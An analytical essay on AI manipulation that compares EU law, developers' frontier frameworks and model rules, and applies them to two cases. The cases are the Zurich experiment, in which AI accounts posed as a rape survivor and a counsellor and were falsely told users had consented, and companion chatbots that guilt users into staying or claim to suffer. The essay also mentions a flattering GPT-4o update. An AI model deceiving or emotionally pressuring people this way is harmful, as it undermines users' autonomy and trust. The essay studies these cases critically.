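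Lawyers disagree about how much intent matters. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as banning a system only if the company providing or using it intends to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The Act supports the think tank's reading because it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Under recital 29, which explains the article, the harm need not be intended.

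It is still unclear how a technique could be "purposefully" manipulative if nobody intended it to be. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone designing them. On that view, the article could cover a chatbot therapist that learned from user ratings to encourage gullible users to take drugs. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could give more weight to "purposefully".

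Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or specific socio-economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability services. The technique need not be hidden or deceptive, but significant harm must again result or be likely. A lender's chatbot that openly pesters people in debt to take a ruinous loan could break this rule. The list of vulnerabilities is short and doesn't include grief, even though a recently widowed man may be much easier to exploit than a cheerful pensioner.

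Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that neither ban applies unless a system distorts behaviour beyond what the guidelines call *lawful persuasion*. The guidelines describe a lawful persuader as someone who is open about their aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people free to decide, though they may appeal to feelings as well as reason. A manipulator usually works covertly and often gains at the other person's expense. The Commission therefore uses covertness, autonomy and interests together, but does not say how to judge a case when these criteria conflict.

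Privacy World points out that hidden influence may therefore be permitted when it benefits the user. The man with a phobia of needles had a friend who got him to a hospital without mentioning the injection. If a health app had done the same, it would have deceived him about something he cared about but would hardly have caused him significant harm.

### Models that could sway a population

Regulators also worry about models that could change the minds of a whole electorate. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with this risk. Its chairs, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, call the code a voluntary tool that developers of the most advanced models can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code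 must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but does not require the influence to be undetectable. It also lists persuasion as a means, alongside deception and personalised targeting. A developer might therefore have to assess the risk from a model that argued openly for a candidate, solely because the model was so persuasive.

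Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar idea to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Reaching the threshold would not automatically stop a release. The company would write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and one of its own governance bodies would decide whether to accept it. In deciding, the company could consider whether a competitor already offered a similar model with weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary on the April 2026 version, criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment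 with limited external accountability.

The company calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. For a model that reaches it, the company recommends the lowest of its three levels of security against theft, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. In experiments with Gemini, its researchers counted an attempt to bypass someone's judgment as a harm even if it failed. But the framework covers only harm on an enormous scale, so a chatbot that cheated one nurse, or even a thousand, would fall far below the threshold.

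OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, also set a threshold for persuasion. It reserved the highest rating for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

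### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The first version, announced in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would have ruled out not only manipulation but also legitimate persuasion, such as the conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. By February 2025, OpenAI instead wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a rule from the 2025 version against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

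In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no later revision up to 24 November. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found these most basic commitments unchanged.

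The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is built around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that he is a convinced Democrat and asks about a Supreme Court decision. ChatGPT should still give him the arguments of both sides unless he explicitly asks for a partisan answer.

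Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have more latitude. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that they, like users, can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. So a pension company may presumably have its chatbot promote its own fund, but it may not have the chatbot undermine customers' autonomy. Someone still has to decide whether failing to mention the fund's charges would undermine it.

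The Spec is stricter than European law about well-meant manipulation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A model may remind a user that he could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction that he will regret it as a decision he has already made. A chatbot that got the man with the phobia to go to hospital by not mentioning the needle would break this rule, even if the treatment saved his life.

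Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, had already pointed to significant gaps. Its example is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which violated OpenAI's Spec at the time. On the day the new Spec appeared, OpenAI also changed the free version of GPT-6 to make it less flattering.

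Anthropic condemns manipulative methods more explicitly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The requirement for emotional appeals is close to Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation.

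As a rough check, the constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic treats concealment as a symptom of manipulation rather than part of its definition. That seems wise, because a chatbot that openly nagged a user for an hour could be exploiting a weakness and still pass the check. These rules cover Claude's own attempts to influence the people it talks to. Anthropic's separate rules about harm apply if a user wants help writing a manipulative advertisement.

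The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition requires neither harm nor a bad method, so it includes a man who lures his wife to her own surprise party. Its breadth matters less than it would in a law, because the report informs governments and does not forbid anything.

### Harm or method?

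The largest difference between these rules is that the EU's ban applies only when significant harm occurs or is likely, while Anthropic, and to some extent OpenAI, object to the method whether or not it hurts anyone.

Lawmakers have good reasons to make harm a condition of the ban. It would be unjust to fine a company 7 per cent of its turnover for a remark that experts cannot agree is manipulative. A ban on every method that exploits a bias would also cover much ordinary advertising, which recital 29 protects when it is otherwise lawful. Other European laws, such as the one on unfair commercial practices, already cover many lesser tricks.

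But the requirement makes the ban hard to enforce. A regulator must show what the nurse would have done if she had known about the charges, and how much worse off she is. The ban may not cover a chatbot that tricks a million people out of €5 each, unless the regulator can treat their losses as one significant harm.

A developer, by contrast, can train its model to stop using a method without punishing anyone, and if the rule turns out to be too strict, the main harm is a duller chatbot. Anthropic also supports strict rules because, as AI systems become more capable and influential, people increasingly need to be able to trust what the systems tell them, and a deception that looks harmless in one conversation can damage that trust.

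Developers' rules are weak in that developers enforce them and can rewrite them whenever they like. OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice between August and October 2026. A user who thinks ChatGPT has manipulated her cannot enforce the Spec in court as she could a statute.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum that then had about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,783 comments there without telling the forum, whose rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators informed the members in April 2025.

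The accounts posed as people. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the models not to lie about facts or real events but allowed them to invent a persona with past experiences. They also told the models that the users had given informed consent, which was false.

The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, compares three kinds of AI comment. The model wrote generic comments from the post alone. For personalised comments, it was also given the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as estimated by another model from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind imitated comments that had won deltas before. About 18 per cent of the personalised comments won a delta, compared with 17 per cent of the generic ones, 9 per cent of the imitations and roughly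 3 per cent of comments by people.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because the Zurich researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. Prying into people's posting histories seems to have made the personalised comments only slightly more persuasive than the generic ones. This fits the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring also added little.

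The moderators complained to the university and wanted it to prevent publication. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so and that the experiment would have been unrealistic if people had known about it. They said one of them had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. The university replied that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

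### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps.

In five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving so soon, or hinted at a selfie he might like to see first. In others, it implied that it would suffer without him, ignored the goodbye, or described the character grabbing him by the wrist. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a friendly chatbot can be built without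 them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative reply to their goodbye sent up to 14 times as many further messages as those who received an ordinary one. The multiple is large partly because few people say much more after a chatbot says goodbye back. Hints about something the user would miss worked best. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. Clingy or controlling replies also made them more likely to say they would give up the app.

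Replika's chatbot used such tactics in 31 per cent of goodbyes. When *Wired* reported on the research in October 2025, a Replika spokesperson said the company designed its product to let users log off easily and even encouraged them to take breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study and so could not comment. The experiments used short conversations with people who had no long attachment to the chatbot, so they cannot show how the same replies affect long-term users.

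### Applying the criteria

The table shows the result for each case under each of the six main criteria that discourse analysts and philosophers have proposed. "Yes" means the criterion supports calling the case manipulation.

| Case | Power | Interest | Covertness | Intention | Exploited processing | Rules of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | Doubtful: the researchers belong to an elite, but posed as ordinary users | Doubtful: posters wanted to hear counterarguments | Yes: hidden identity and purpose | Yes | Probably: invented experience made the source seem reliable | Partly: real arguments, with some false testimony |
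| Companion apps | Partly: the company controls the chatbot, but the user can leave | Probably: the company gains time that the user meant to spend elsewhere | Mostly no: the emotional pressure is plain to see | Unknown | Yes: curiosity, guilt and politeness | Yes, if the rules apply at all |

The two cases differ most in how covert they are. People on r/changemyview knew that commenters were trying to persuade them, since that is what the forum is for, but not that some commenters were AI systems with invented life stories. The man saying goodnight to his chatbot knows he is talking to a machine, and a reply such as "Leaving already?" hides very little. Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, would condemn the experiment but would probably call most of the chatbot's replies to goodbyes pressure instead. They could still object that the app conceals its commercial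 aim, although most users could guess that a company wants them to keep using its product.

The researchers' intentions are well documented, because they wrote the prompts and described their plan. They meant to change the posters' minds and to conceal who was doing it, even if, as they would say, they wanted to warn the public about persuasive AI and not to win anyone over to a cause. No comparable record is available for the apps, because De Freitas and colleagues could see only the replies. A designer may have written an instruction to keep users talking, or a model may have learned clingy behavior from ratings or romantic fiction. By Klenk's standard, the companies could be manipulating users without having planned to, if they kept a method that holds users and did not care whether it gives them a reason to stay.

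In terms of his interests, a poster who received a strong objection to his opinion got what he came for. But he never agreed to be a research subject, and if he wanted the objection from a human, the experiment disregarded his wishes. These are complaints about rights, which do not depend on whether he was worse off, and the sick man tricked into hospital could make them too. The app's user has a clearer complaint about his interests, because he wanted to go to bed. His loss is tiny if he stays for two more minutes but serious if he stays until three every night.

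The experiment's comments fare unevenly under the rules of argument. Many offered reasons that would be just as good whoever wrote them. But the invented rape survivor's comment supported an opinion with an experience that never happened, which breaks the Argument Scheme Rule of pragma-dialectics. The poster could not easily challenge it, since few people would cross-examine a rape survivor.

Applying the ten rules to a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay is a little artificial, because the chatbot is not defending an opinion. If we treat "stay a bit longer" as its standpoint, the chatbot breaks the Relevance Rule by offering pity instead of a reason, and it comes close to breaking the Freedom Rule when it ignores the user's goodbye. The psychological criterion fits the apps much better, because the experiments show that curiosity and annoyance kept people in the conversation.

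### What the rules would decide

The European ban would probably cover neither case. The Zurich experiment may fall outside its scope because it took place mostly before February 2025, a Swiss university ran it, and the AI Act exempts some scientific research. Even if the experiment were in scope, a regulator would have to show that changing someone's mind about a topic such as tipping in restaurants was likely to cause significant harm. The blatant deception satisfies only one of the ban's four conditions.

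Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since August 2026, would be more useful against a similar scheme today. It requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. No one has to prove harm. A label would also have satisfied the moderators' rule, but the experiments on disclosure suggest it might not have made the comments much less persuasive.

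The main obstacle to a case against the companion apps is again the size of the harm. Recital 29 allows for harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could build a case around users who lost sleep, work or friends. De Freitas and colleagues measured extra messages, which are not evidence of those losses. Article 5(1)(b) would help if the users were children, because it lists age as a vulnerability. A lonely adult would have to argue that loneliness is a "specific social situation", and the Act's examples, such as extreme poverty, suggest that the phrase means something else.

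Neither case comes near Google DeepMind's threshold or the kind of risk that the EU's code of practice describes. The Zurich experiment changed a few hundred opinions, which is not severe harm, and clingy goodbyes don't sway an electorate. The Zurich results might still matter to developers that must assess their models under the code, because they suggest what the same method could do with a hundred thousand accounts in an election.

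The developers' own rules are much stricter on both. OpenAI's February 2025 Spec, which appeared while the Zurich experiment was running, allowed general political persuasion but prohibited content that exploits a particular person's characteristics to manipulate them. A comment based on a poster's guessed ethnicity and politics would break this rule if its arguments depended on a false persona. Anthropic's later constitution would also prohibit the invented survivor, because Claude could hardly disclose how it was influencing the poster without losing the effect. It would prohibit a chatbot from keeping a user talking by claiming to suffer when the user leaves, unless the claim were true.

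These rules did not prevent the experiment, and one reason is that the model's instructions falsely stated that the posters had consented. A model that relied on this statement, which it had no way to check, would have treated the posters as willing participants in a study, and playing a character for willing participants might have been harmless. The rules also don't cover every companion app, since an app company can choose a model whose developer has no such rules, or train its own.

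Authorities have sometimes acted against companion apps on grounds other than manipulation. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 over its handling of personal data and its lack of proper age checks. The authority did not have to decide whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone.
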